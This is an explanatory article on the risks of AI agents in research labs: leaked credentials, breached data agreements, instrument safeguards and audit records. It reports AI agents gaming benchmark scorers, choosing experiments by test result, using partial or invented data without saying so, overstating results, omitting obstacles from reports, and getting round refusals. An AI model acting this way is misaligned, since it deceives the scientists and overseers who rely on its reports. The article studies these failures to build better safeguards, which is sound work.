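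The study confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials, with 1,708 separate problems among them. Malicious authors wrote 83 of these skills and careless authors wrote the other 437. Of the carelessly written skills, 352 exposed information mainly through printed output, and these accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in that group (73.5%). Another 77 handled credentials insecurely, for instance by passing them as part of a command, which other users of a shared login node can often see while the command runs. Five left credentials in files, and one of them wrote a private key for signing software to a temporary folder that every user of the machine could normally read.

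Chen and colleagues also state that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution, but their own test results don't support this. They counted a skill as leaking in normal use if it leaked in at least two of its three ordinary runs. Only 283 of the 520 did (54%), of which 83 were malicious and 200 were carelessly written. The other 237 leaked only after the researchers planted a hostile instruction, or in just one ordinary run. The 200 carelessly written skills amount to about one in every 85 sampled. The sample came from an open marketplace, so the rate in a curated scientific library may be quite different.

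A leak to the provider is less serious than theft, because the provider has little reason to use a scientist's key and will probably delete it within weeks. But the provider's deletion schedule doesn't cover the results saved on the laptop or the transcripts that an institution keeps. Anthropic removes recognisable keys from conversations that users send in as safety feedback, but describes no such step for ordinary requests.

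Authors had also written keys directly into 107 skills. These keys mostly endanger the authors, since anyone who installs the skill can use them. Scientists face the same risk when they publish the code behind a paper, particularly if an agent wrote it and put a working key in the script. About 72% of the cases in the study showed signs that the author had used an AI assistant. That doesn't prove that assistants cause the problem, because Chen and colleagues don't give the share for skills without written-in keys. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, most authors removed the keys, but the same keys remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made. The owner of a published key therefore has to cancel it as well as delete it.

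### When reading a file breaks a data agreement

Suppose the patient cohort came from a repository run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). To use controlled-access genomic data, a researcher submits a request naming the people and institutions involved and signs an agreement not to pass the data to anyone else. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, an NIH notice from March 2025, states that sharing this data through prompts with public generative AI tools, such as third-party tools, violates the agreement's ban on transferring it.

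Under this rule, the student may have broken the agreement as soon as rows from the cohort's sample table left the cluster, even though nobody stole them and the provider may delete them a month later.

The underlying rule is broader than the notice and bars distribution to any entity not identified in the request, unless NIH approves it in writing. A company under contract to the university is still an outside entity. A university might argue that its paid business subscription isn't a "public" tool. This argument has some force because the notice doesn't define the word, but the university would be unwise to rely on it given the broader rule.

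It also matters which part of a file the agent reads, because the column headings probably reveal nothing about a patient but the row below them does. Having the agent summarise the table on the cluster and read only the summary would be safer, but the rule also covers derivatives of the data, so the student would need to check whether the summary counts as one.

A draft policy proposed in December 2025 would widen NIH's protections by requiring institutions to protect eleven types of human data throughout the data's life cycle, even if they don't share the data through a repository (NIH, 2025). One type is transcriptomic data, which measure gene activity. The student's single-cell data would therefore fall under the policy if the cells were human and NIH funded the work, unless the donors had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low. The agent would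 then be handling protected data as soon as it opened the failed job's input folder, before it accessed the cohort.

The draft has not become a rule. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and released them as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the proposal as under consideration. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) did revise the terms for developers who work with controlled-access data. For now, laboratories have to work from the 2025 notice, in which NIH also promised further guidance on generative AI.

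### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Scientists also worry about losing credit for unpublished ideas, which no data-use agreement covers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that agents had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, searching public DNA databases for reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), and collected 3,500 candidates. One agent noticed an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, with a repeating pattern of DNA beside its gene, but the system's function is still unknown.

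Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published the work, but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Mestre shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript describing the enzymes. Reporters reviewed messages, figures and conversations that appear to show Claude's extensive involvement in his research. These records confirm that Claude received such material, but not that Anthropic used it.

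Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on his work. He did not accuse the company of taking it deliberately, and told CNN he couldn't demonstrate that. He thought it more plausible that people with prior knowledge had guided the search more than Anthropic's announcement implied, according to the CNN article, which Scripps News republished as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

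Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. Anthropic's consumer plans let users permit training on their chats, so the company may have been referring only to the models in this project, though its wording doesn't make that clear.

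Some evidence makes Mestre's suspicion understandable. The enzymes are rare, and the RNA genes beside them are hard to tell apart from random sequence. The agents also used a 2022 experiment that the Copenhagen team had analysed a year earlier and discussed with Claude. But that experiment and the DNA databases were available to others. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field already knew of the systems. In 2023, a company Mestre had advised filed a patent that included the enzymes he had found. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from, and the report's lead author had trained with one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Two groups could reach the same result from this starting point without a leak, and nothing made public so far shows that a leak occurred.

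The suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out because a fact about nature contains no record of where somebody learned it. Chen and colleagues could trace their fake keys because each contained a unique marker, but the enzyme's gene is in public databases. The same report could come from a model trained on Mestre's drafts, a biologist who had heard about the work at a conference, or an agent that reasoned from the public data.

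Anthropic holds most of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. It has not published the exact prompts, and releasing them with the agents' full transcripts would help show how much its scientists guided the search. The claim about training is harder to check. Someone would have to search the training data for Mestre's drafts, and Anthropic can't simply publish its records of users' conversations, because they contain other people's secrets. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence, but even if the auditor found nothing, people might still have passed the idea along.

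Mestre had started using Claude Science only the month before. He is now ending his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models, where he will have to trust a similar promise.

### Local models, enclaves and contracts

A research group can avoid sending data to a model provider by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters, and running it on university machines. The context then never leaves those machines, which makes this the most direct way to comply with a ban on disclosure. The group needs suitable hardware and somebody to maintain it, and a model small enough for its own machines is usually less capable than the best commercial ones. Scientists may be tempted to switch back to a commercial model when a problem is hard.

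With a local model, the agent can still send a sequence to a public database or upload a folder to GitHub, and the student still has no permission to use the cohort for an unrelated purpose. If the group trained the model on the cohort, NIH would treat the trained model as a derivative of the data. The group could then share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and would have to give it up when the project closed.

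A secure data enclave is a computing environment where approved researchers can analyse data but not take them away. NIH already allows something similar for imputation, which fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparison with a reference panel of other genomes. Users of one approved server upload their own data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. The results draw on controlled-access genomes in the panel, but users never receive those genomes. An agent could study the cohort in much the same way if it saw only the results the enclave released.

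An enclave fails to contain its data if an agent inside it calls a model outside it. Anthropic says that running Claude Science on a server beside the data keeps the datasets there, except for what Claude reads into the conversation. An enclave therefore needs its own model, or a filter that keeps every participant's data from reaching the outside one. Enclaves can also have security gaps that don't involve agents. *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026), an article in FedTech, a magazine run by a technology seller, describes a federal audit of All of Us, NIH's large health research programme. The auditors recommended technical safeguards against downloading individual participants' data, and NIH agreed.

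Contracts limit what a provider may do with data after they leave the laboratory, but the strictest options aren't available for Claude Science. Anthropic doesn't offer it with zero data retention, under which the company would keep no prompts, or with the agreement that US health-privacy law requires before a company handles patient records for a hospital. Anthropic also doesn't offer it with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system described in the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* that stores retained data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. A laboratory that needs these terms would have to run its agent through another service.

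A commercial contract with the provider is probably adequate for confidential work that no regulation covers, such as an unpublished manuscript, if everyone in the group uses the institution's account. It is not enough for the cohort, because the student needs NIH's permission to send a patient's record to the provider, even if the provider promises to delete it.

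## How agent commands reach laboratory instruments

In self-driving laboratories, software chooses the experiments and automated instruments run them. That software may now be an agent much like the one that investigated the student's failed job. Such an agent could use up a tissue sample that no contract or backup can restore. How much physical harm it can do depends on what the laboratory puts between its tool calls and the instrument.

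### From a tool call to a moving part

Suppose an agent wants a pipetting robot to move 50 microlitres of liquid between two small wells in a plastic plate. The agent writes a tool call that names the wells and the volume. In a well-designed laboratory, validation software checks that both wells exist, that the robot can handle the volume and that the agent has permission to use it. The request then joins a queue, because the robot can do only one job at a time. The instrument's driver then translates the request into the manufacturer's own commands for the motors and pumps. The last safeguard is an interlock, which prevents the instrument from operating in an unsafe state. For example, a door switch can keep an X-ray source off while the door is open, even if the software sends a command to turn it on.

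Some laboratories have a driver but no validation or queue. If an instrument accepts commands over the network and the agent has command-line access, the agent may be able to call the driver directly.

Errors are also harder to recover from. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, point out that existing standards for laboratory devices are designed for software whose commands are set in advance. An agent chooses its commands as it goes and often retries one that failed. Repeating a database query uses almost no resources, but repeating an injection uses up more of the sample, and the first attempt may have worked. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, found that some devices failed without returning an error, so their agent couldn't tell whether a command had worked.

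Serious mistakes can break equipment or release something toxic. *Safe-SDL* (2026) argues that laboratories should assume that AI models will always be unreliable and put independent barriers between a planning error and its physical consequences. This seems right even though models keep improving, because a rare error still matters if nobody can undo it.

### A bounded agent in Toronto

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a team at the University of Toronto, gives a detailed example of such barriers. The team connected an agent to an LC-MS, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture and helps identify them by mass. The system has three layers. Researchers and the agent share a "project room", a web page with a conversation, the plate layout, the results and the controls. The agent reads the results and proposes the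 next measurement. It has no direct connection to the instrument, so laboratory services validate the proposal, run the instrument and record what happened.

Before a series of measurements, the agent drafts limits that cover the objective, the instrument's settings, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it may measure. A researcher approves the limits once and separately switches on "agent execution". The agent can then choose and submit measurements without asking again.

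Each request must pass a series of software checks. The program that runs the agent first confirms that execution is enabled, that nobody has triggered the emergency stop and that the request fits the campaign's limits. Next, the laboratory's records system confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user may access. A service on the instrument's computer then checks the settings against an approved list, reserves the instrument and makes sure the queue has room. Finally, the software watches for runs that fail to start. If a request fails a check, the software returns the reason.

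The team tested the system on a reaction that turns a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into a dye. The agent proposed six oxidants or oxidant mixtures in four amounts each, and chemists reviewed the design. With four controls, this made 28 wells, which people filled by hand. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted them and flagged failures. It got usable data from 26 wells and found that potassium permanganate produced by far the most dye. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software gave the same result.

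The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not switched on agent execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
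| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Two injections spent on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

Most of these were housekeeping errors, but the first concerned authority. When the software refused the injection, the agent posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review. Agents in other settings have looked for a way around such refusals. Two things may have helped: the error message explained the problem, and the agent's instructions described a refusal as information to act on. A single case can't show how much either contributed.

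The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. During that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results, and it made no request that the checks should have refused. The agent never tried to use unapproved settings or exceed its allowed number of injections. This is a good sign for the agent, but it also means that some of the most important checks were not really tested.

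### A limit changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval process.

The researcher was entitled to make this change, which turned out to be unnecessary because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But it showed that anyone who could edit the record storing the limit could give the agent more injections without triggering an approval request. The Toronto agent had no permission to change its own limits, but an agent running under a researcher's account, with the researcher's database password, might be able to do so.

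The limit didn't cover another 11 injections that the agent made before the researcher approved the campaign. The switch for agent execution permits single injections outside a campaign, so a laboratory would need a separate limit to cap an agent's total use of a sample.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single campaign can prove little. They tested one reaction on one instrument with one model, Claude Opus 5. Nobody used the emergency stop, which blocks new requests but doesn't interrupt an injection already under way. Letting an operation finish may be acceptable for a measurement lasting a few minutes, but not for an overheating reactor. The checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous.

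Mistakes in measurement also usually do little harm. A standard injection in this study used 0.2 microlitres, so an unnecessary repeat wasted very little. The team next plans to let the agent choose which reactions to prepare. At that stage, a repeated command could add the oxidant twice.

### Approvals that fit only one action

Zhu and colleagues at Shiyanjia Lab proposed the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) in June 2026. It would make an approval much harder to alter. Each instrument would have a controller, a program that receives agents' requests and operates the hardware. The controller would publish a digitally signed description of the instrument's operations and their physical limits, and give each operation a safety class.

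| Class | Operations | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| **S0** | Emergency stops | Always allowed |
| **S1** | Routine, reversible and harmless | None |
| **S2** | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | A new approval, or a standing one that covers many such operations |
| **S3** | Hazardous, such as lasers, high voltage or robots near people | A new approval from a safety authority, and confirmation that the interlocks are in a safe state |

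An approval takes the form of an operator-confirmation token, a small file that the person approving the action signs digitally. The token names the task, the instrument, the operation and the approver, and gives an expiry time and a number that works only once. It also contains a hash of the parameters. A hash function, in this case SHA-256, turns any text into a number of fixed length. Changing even one character of the text produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same one. The protocol computes

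h = SHA-256(instrument, operation, parameters),

after converting the parameters to standard units and putting them in a fixed order.

LAP's walkthrough includes heating a sample with a laser, an S3 operation. Suppose the agent requests 2 watts for 30 seconds. The controller holds the task for authorisation. A safety officer sees the actual values and the hazards, then approves the task by signing a token that contains the hash of "laser 1, anneal, 30 s, 2 W". The controller computes the hash of the task it is about to run and switches on the laser, provided the two hashes match, the signature is valid, the token hasn't expired and the interlocks are in a safe state.

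If the agent then changes the power to 3 watts and reuses the same token, the hashes no longer match and the controller rejects the command. It also rejects a second run at 2 watts, because the token's one-time number has already been used. Writing the power as 2,000 milliwatts doesn't change the hash, because the controller converts the value to watts before hashing. If a signed hash had covered the Toronto campaign's limits, changing the limit from 20 to 30 would have invalidated the approval and required the researcher to approve the campaign again.

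A token can't guarantee that the approved action is safe. If a technician puts the wrong sample under the laser, every number still matches. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping track of physical samples depends on barcodes, robots and human procedures that the protocol can't enforce. The safety officer might also sign without reading, or a laboratory might label a hazardous operation S1 to avoid approvals. An attacker who has taken over a controller could make it ignore tokens, so the physical interlocks remain necessary.

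LAP is only a proposal, and its specification reports no implementation. The first test it plans is a simulated X-ray instrument on a laptop. But one of its main ideas, checking a hash before execution, has already worked with real equipment. Bai and colleagues had an agent write a 236-command program for a pipetting robot, which mixed chemicals to make quantum dots (tiny crystals that emit light). After a person approved the plan and the agent tested the program in a simulator, the system recorded the program's hash. The software between the agent and the robot would then reject any altered version. This system had no signed, single-use token.

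### Whether agents recognise laboratory hazards

A person or program has to notice a hazard before anyone can put it in the right safety class. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could notice hazards, using photographs from a robot's cameras of 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. It based its safety criteria on US workplace rules and sorted the tasks into four risk levels. These levels also run from S0 to S3 but don't match LAP's classes. In *LABSHIELD*, S0 means a harmless operation and S3 means one that the model should refuse.

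The 33 models first answered multiple-choice questions. They then had to list the unsafe factors in a scene, identify the hazards and write a plan, which could include stopping or refusing. People with relevant training scored 87.3 out of 100 on this second part, while the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7.

That 53.7% score is an average of ten measures, not the share of the time that GPT-5.2 was safe. Several of them penalise a model for listing hazards that the experts hadn't listed. GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the experts' unsafe factors, but more than half of the factors it named weren't on their list. Warning too often is annoying but much less dangerous than missing a hazard. The results for the two higher risk levels are more worrying. GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in 32.9% of those tasks and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on this measure, in 22.9%, compared with 5.5% for people. Models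 also tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is common in laboratories.

Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to performance on the harder part. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o scored 41.7 on safety and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.2. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 study that similarly concluded that doing well on questions about a scientific field didn't reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

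The models in *LABSHIELD* date from March 2026 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. More recent tests mainly measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, which is a different skill from spotting a hazard. Bai and colleagues cite RoboHarm, a September benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra and other models controlling real robots followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that a laboratory's safeguards must not depend on the model refusing. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) introduces a broader set of 36 tasks for agents that control robot arms. One group involves hazardous liquids in a laboratory, and another involves changing a setting that permanently limits the robot's reach.

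Ordinary software can enforce some safety rules without relying on the agent's judgement. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into programs that monitor an agent's actions. One example is a rule against mixing something with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. Deciding where such a rule applies is difficult. Two of the six oxidant systems in Toronto deliberately combined sodium hypochlorite with another chemical, so a monitor that banned every such mixture would have blocked a third of the screen.

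### Testing commands on a digital twin

Many errors can't be detected from a command alone because they depend on the state of the laboratory. A command to draw 50 microlitres works if the well is full but draws air if it is empty. A digital twin is a computer model of the laboratory that tracks this state and stays linked to the real equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a digital twin called VERID. Before the robot runs any block of commands, VERID copies the current state of the laboratory and runs the block on the copy. It tracks the volume in each well, the supply of pipette tips, the positions of equipment and the passage of time, and rejects commands that would fail.

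In one experiment, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye at once. VERID rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips, leaving the eighth dry. This avoided a collision but caused an error that the twin did not model. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, which later added about 4.9 microlitres to doses that should have been 12 microlitres. Only the eighth tip was accurate, but its readings were so much lower than the others' that it looked faulty. The agent found the cause itself by repeating the test with a different tip left dry.

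In another experiment, the agent had to dilute dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration at each step. VERID accepted the plan, but the robot released the liquid at the very bottom of each well, where the dense dye settled. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, the liquid would be about 25 times as concentrated as intended after ten steps. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing, and a person watching the video identified the exact cause. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changing how the robot mixed the liquid largely fixed the problem.

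Delley and colleagues used only food dyes and water, so nothing dangerous could happen. In a drug experiment, the same dilution error could make a harmless dose appear toxic or a weak drug appear strong, without breaking anything or setting off an alarm.

A digital twin can check only what its designers have modelled. Bai and colleagues note that their twin's collision checks covered the shapes it contained, but chemical hazards and very precise grasping needed further checks during the real run. They also limited the robot's speed and used force sensors to stop it if it made unexpected contact. These protections still work when the simulation is wrong, although a force sensor can't detect a wrong concentration.

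### Approving a campaign or each action

If the Toronto researcher had needed to approve every injection, they would have had to answer 20 requests instead of one. The instrument reached 13 of the wells during the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message, so either the researcher would have had to stay available or the instrument would have stood idle. The researcher would also have had little to judge in the extra requests, because the wells, volume and settings were already within approved limits. People who approve a stream of routine requests tend to stop reading them. The quantum-dot experiment needed 236 commands, so approving each one would have been impractical.

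Someone who approves a whole campaign is also more likely to notice dangers than someone who approves each step separately. Zhu and colleagues give the example of making a compound that reacts with air and then measuring it in open air, where each step may look normal on its own. Under LAP, a coordinating program would also pass on warnings about a sample's condition, but only in laboratories that install one.

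The main weakness of campaign approval is that the person decides before seeing any results. If the first reaction produces unexpected heat or gas, the remaining reactions are still approved. A campaign therefore needs conditions that trigger an automatic pause and a call to a person. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested such a pause.

The limits should also be chosen carefully, because they can affect how the agent works. The Toronto team replayed its data in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits on the number of injections. With tight limits, the agent chose promising wells first and typically measured the best one on about its seventh injection. When the limit was high enough to cover all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection. The team ran that version only once, so the difference may not be reliable, but it suggests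 that an agent with a generous limit can use more of a scarce sample before finding anything useful.

For measurements like those in Toronto, one approval for the whole campaign is better, provided that changing the limits requires a new approval. Lasers, high pressure and other serious hazards justify a separate decision each time, as LAP proposes. However, LAP seems too permissive about S2 operations, because it would allow a standing approval for using up an irreplaceable sample as well as an expensive reagent. A laboratory can buy more reagent but can't replace a patient's only biopsy, so somebody should have to approve that particular use.

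## What an audit can and cannot reconstruct

An approval shows what somebody allowed an agent to do, but an auditor needs records made while the agent was working to find out what it did. Suppose the student's agent repaired the failed sequencing job overnight. Three weeks later, a data officer at the university notices in the cluster's file-access log that the student's account opened the patient cohort's sample table at two in the morning. The student was asleep then and knows only that the job now works. The officer has to decide whether to report a breach to NIH.

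### Four questions for the auditor

The officer needs to know what the agent executed, what it had read by then, whether opening the table served the student's request, and whether the agent's report to the student was accurate. No single record is enough to establish all four.

| Question | Best record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the agent execute?** | The tool-call log (each tool the model requested, with its inputs and result) and the execution log (the code that ran and its output) | What happened inside a script or a remote job |
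| **What had the agent read?** | The full conversation, including file contents and command output | Files that a script opened without printing anything |
| **Did the step serve the task?** | The student's request, any approved plan and the agent's written reasoning | The real cause of the agent's choice |
| **Does the report match the work?** | The final report, compared with the execution log and the saved files | Anything the agent left out of the report, unless somebody looks for it |

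The officer could easily confuse the first two questions, because the cluster's file-access log looks the same whether a script searched the cohort's table and printed only "no match" or printed the table's first five rows. Only printing the rows discloses the cohort's data to an outside company.

An audit can less easily establish whether a step served the task, because a list of commands doesn't show what prompted them. The agent's written reasoning can help. METR found that the OpenAI agents it investigated often wrote openly that they meant to fool their benchmark's scorer. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record, because newer models solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

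Software can already log an agent's prompts, decisions and tool calls. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, treats that part as solved and argues that the open question is what a scientifically adequate record must contain. It calls for a record that links each decision to the data, tools and model version behind it. The model version matters because a provider can replace a model partway through a long project.

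### What Claude Science records

Whenever the agent in Claude Science saves a figure, dataset or report, the app attaches a provenance record of how the file was made. According to Anthropic, the record contains the conversation around the save, a script for reproducing the file, a log of every command that ran, the version of every installed package, and any findings from a reviewer agent. The script and the log can differ, and Anthropic tells users to trust the log when they do, so a scientist who publishes only the script is publishing the less reliable of the two.

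This is probably better than what most scientists keep by hand. Jérôme Lecoq, who used the app to write literature reviews, told Mackenzie that it gave "much more information about provenance". But it has several gaps for the officer's inquiry.

The record is organised around saved files. Anthropic defines a file's execution log as the part of the session that produced that version of the file. Opening the cohort's table may not have produced a saved file, so the command could be missing from every execution log. It would still be in the session's notebook, which holds each block of code with its output, unless the student had deleted the session. Files that the agent wrote but didn't save disappear a few hours after the session ends. Deleting a saved file permanently removes all its versions.

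Work on the cluster is only partly visible from the laptop. The app has a record of the script it sent and what came back, but only the cluster can record which other files the job opened. The list of installed packages covers only the environment where the app runs its own code, so the auditor would need the job's script or the cluster's records to learn which software the job used.

Skills create a similar gap because the agent can run a skill's script without reading it. The log would then contain the command that started the diagnostic script but not necessarily the script's contents, so the officer would need the exact version of the skill to learn what the script did. Claude Science helps by recording the commit from which a user imported a skill from GitHub, but users can edit a skill after adding it.

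An auditor also has to consider who could have changed the record. Claude Science keeps it on the student's computer, in a folder protected mainly by the operating system's permissions. The app treats each saved version as permanent, but the student can open and alter the folder. Anthropic says the agent's own code is also allowed to write to the project's folder of saved files. The officer has no particular reason to suspect tampering, but can't treat the folder as independent evidence.

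A university with an Enterprise plan can get a separate, read-only transcript of its members' sessions. This feature is still in beta. Anthropic notes that it doesn't capture sessions in organisations that have turned on the settings for US health-privacy law, so the institutions most likely to hold patient records don't get the best copy of their sessions.

### Agents that review other agents

Few scientists will read an execution log after every task, so Claude Science has a second agent do it. Anthropic's *The reviewer* describes an agent that reads the first agent's recent answers, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record, and looks for claims that don't match. It can catch a result the first agent reported as computed when nothing ran, a number that contradicts its source file, or a reference whose link leads to a different article. It runs automatically on most subscription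 plans, but users on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, have to turn it on for each session.

The reviewer agent doesn't repeat any analysis. It can object if a conclusion doesn't follow from the method, but it doesn't judge whether the method suited the research question. When the reviewer finds a problem, the first agent either corrects its work or explains why the finding doesn't apply, so a busy scientist may leave the matter to the two agents. Anthropic says the reviewer reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

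A reviewer that checks claims will also tend to miss omissions. The student's agent could truthfully report that a wrong path had caused the failure and that the corrected job had finished, without mentioning the cohort, and every claim would match the record. Users can add their own checks, so a laboratory could have the reviewer list every folder outside the project that the agent opened. This would be worth doing even though the reviewer can't see what a remote job read.

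Biomni, another toolkit for biologists, has a reviewer with a broader scope. According to Biomni's *Scientific Review*, the reviewer checks for scientific errors, misused data and unstated limitations, but only when the user requests a review of a finished answer.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of either reviewer. Stephen Francis, one of the first users of Claude Science, told Mackenzie that testers had asked for a button that makes the app recheck its output sceptically, and that the rechecking noticeably improved accuracy. This is encouraging, but it is one scientist's impression of an early version.

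### Faults that a finished paper hides

The closest thing to such a test is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning study from the first idea to the manuscript. The team invented a task that the systems couldn't have seen in training. A system had to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They then created four situations in which a careless or dishonest researcher might go wrong.

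In one test, each system chose four of 20 datasets for evaluating its method. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, even though the list was shuffled each time. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until it could see the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices that came from the easiest of five difficulty levels then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

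Another test checked whether the systems peeked at the test data, the examples set aside to measure how well a finished method works. The team made 20% or 30% of the answers in these data wrong at random, so a method that didn't peek could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own. In four of those five runs, it reported accuracies between 97.48% and 100%. Agent Laboratory took similar shortcuts in two runs. Neither paper from those two runs disclosed the shortcuts, and some of the papers by The AI Scientist v2 didn't either.

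The team also offered two equally valid measures of success to test whether the systems would report only the more flattering one. They didn't, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed that measure first, and usually reported both when the order was reversed.

The most serious fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Both run several and use an automatic score to pick one. The team gave them sets of five finished experiments, ranked by their results on the training data and on the validation data (examples for comparing methods during development). It then swapped the test results so that the lowest-ranked experiment had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment with the original results, but picked it 49.0% of the time after the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the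 share rose from 1.0% to 10.0%. Choosing by test result makes a method look better than it is, because one of many attempts will do well by luck.

The student's agent could make the same mistake by trying ten settings for the filter that removes damaged cells and reporting only the one with the clearest result, and no individual command in the log would look wrong.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could detect such faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the fault, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge every project twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

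| Fault | Correct judgements from the paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best attempt | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **All four** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

The model identified faulty projects about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require the logs and code behind any research that an AI system carried out. Even with the logs and code, the model flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. In practice, fewer than half of all projects may have a given fault. If 10 in every 100 did, the model would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its flags would be false.

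A current model would probably do better, but the test was in some ways easier than a real audit. The instructions named the fault to look for, the researchers had planted some of the faults, and no agent had tried to hide anything in the logs.

When Nihar Shah presented the work at a conference on research integrity, the developers largely accepted it, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the main findings were "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said the developers don't advocate publishing its output as it is. These responses fairly describe how the developers meant people to use the systems, but they leave users to catch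 faults that, in Shah's words, took "a lot of sleuthing" to find.

NDTV also reports that Nihar Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The preprint more cautiously attributes the invented datasets to a preference for quick solutions that score well. In either case, the finished paper would mislead its readers.

Newer agents also write misleading reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. In November, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced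 these omissions.

The student's job stopped because a file was missing. An agent that couldn't find the sample sheet might make one by guessing each cell's tissue from the file names, and then report only that the analysis had finished.

### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

An audit also depends on someone being able to read the records. The agent that ran measurements in Toronto made 465 tool calls in a small chemistry experiment, and a person could read through them in a day or two. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

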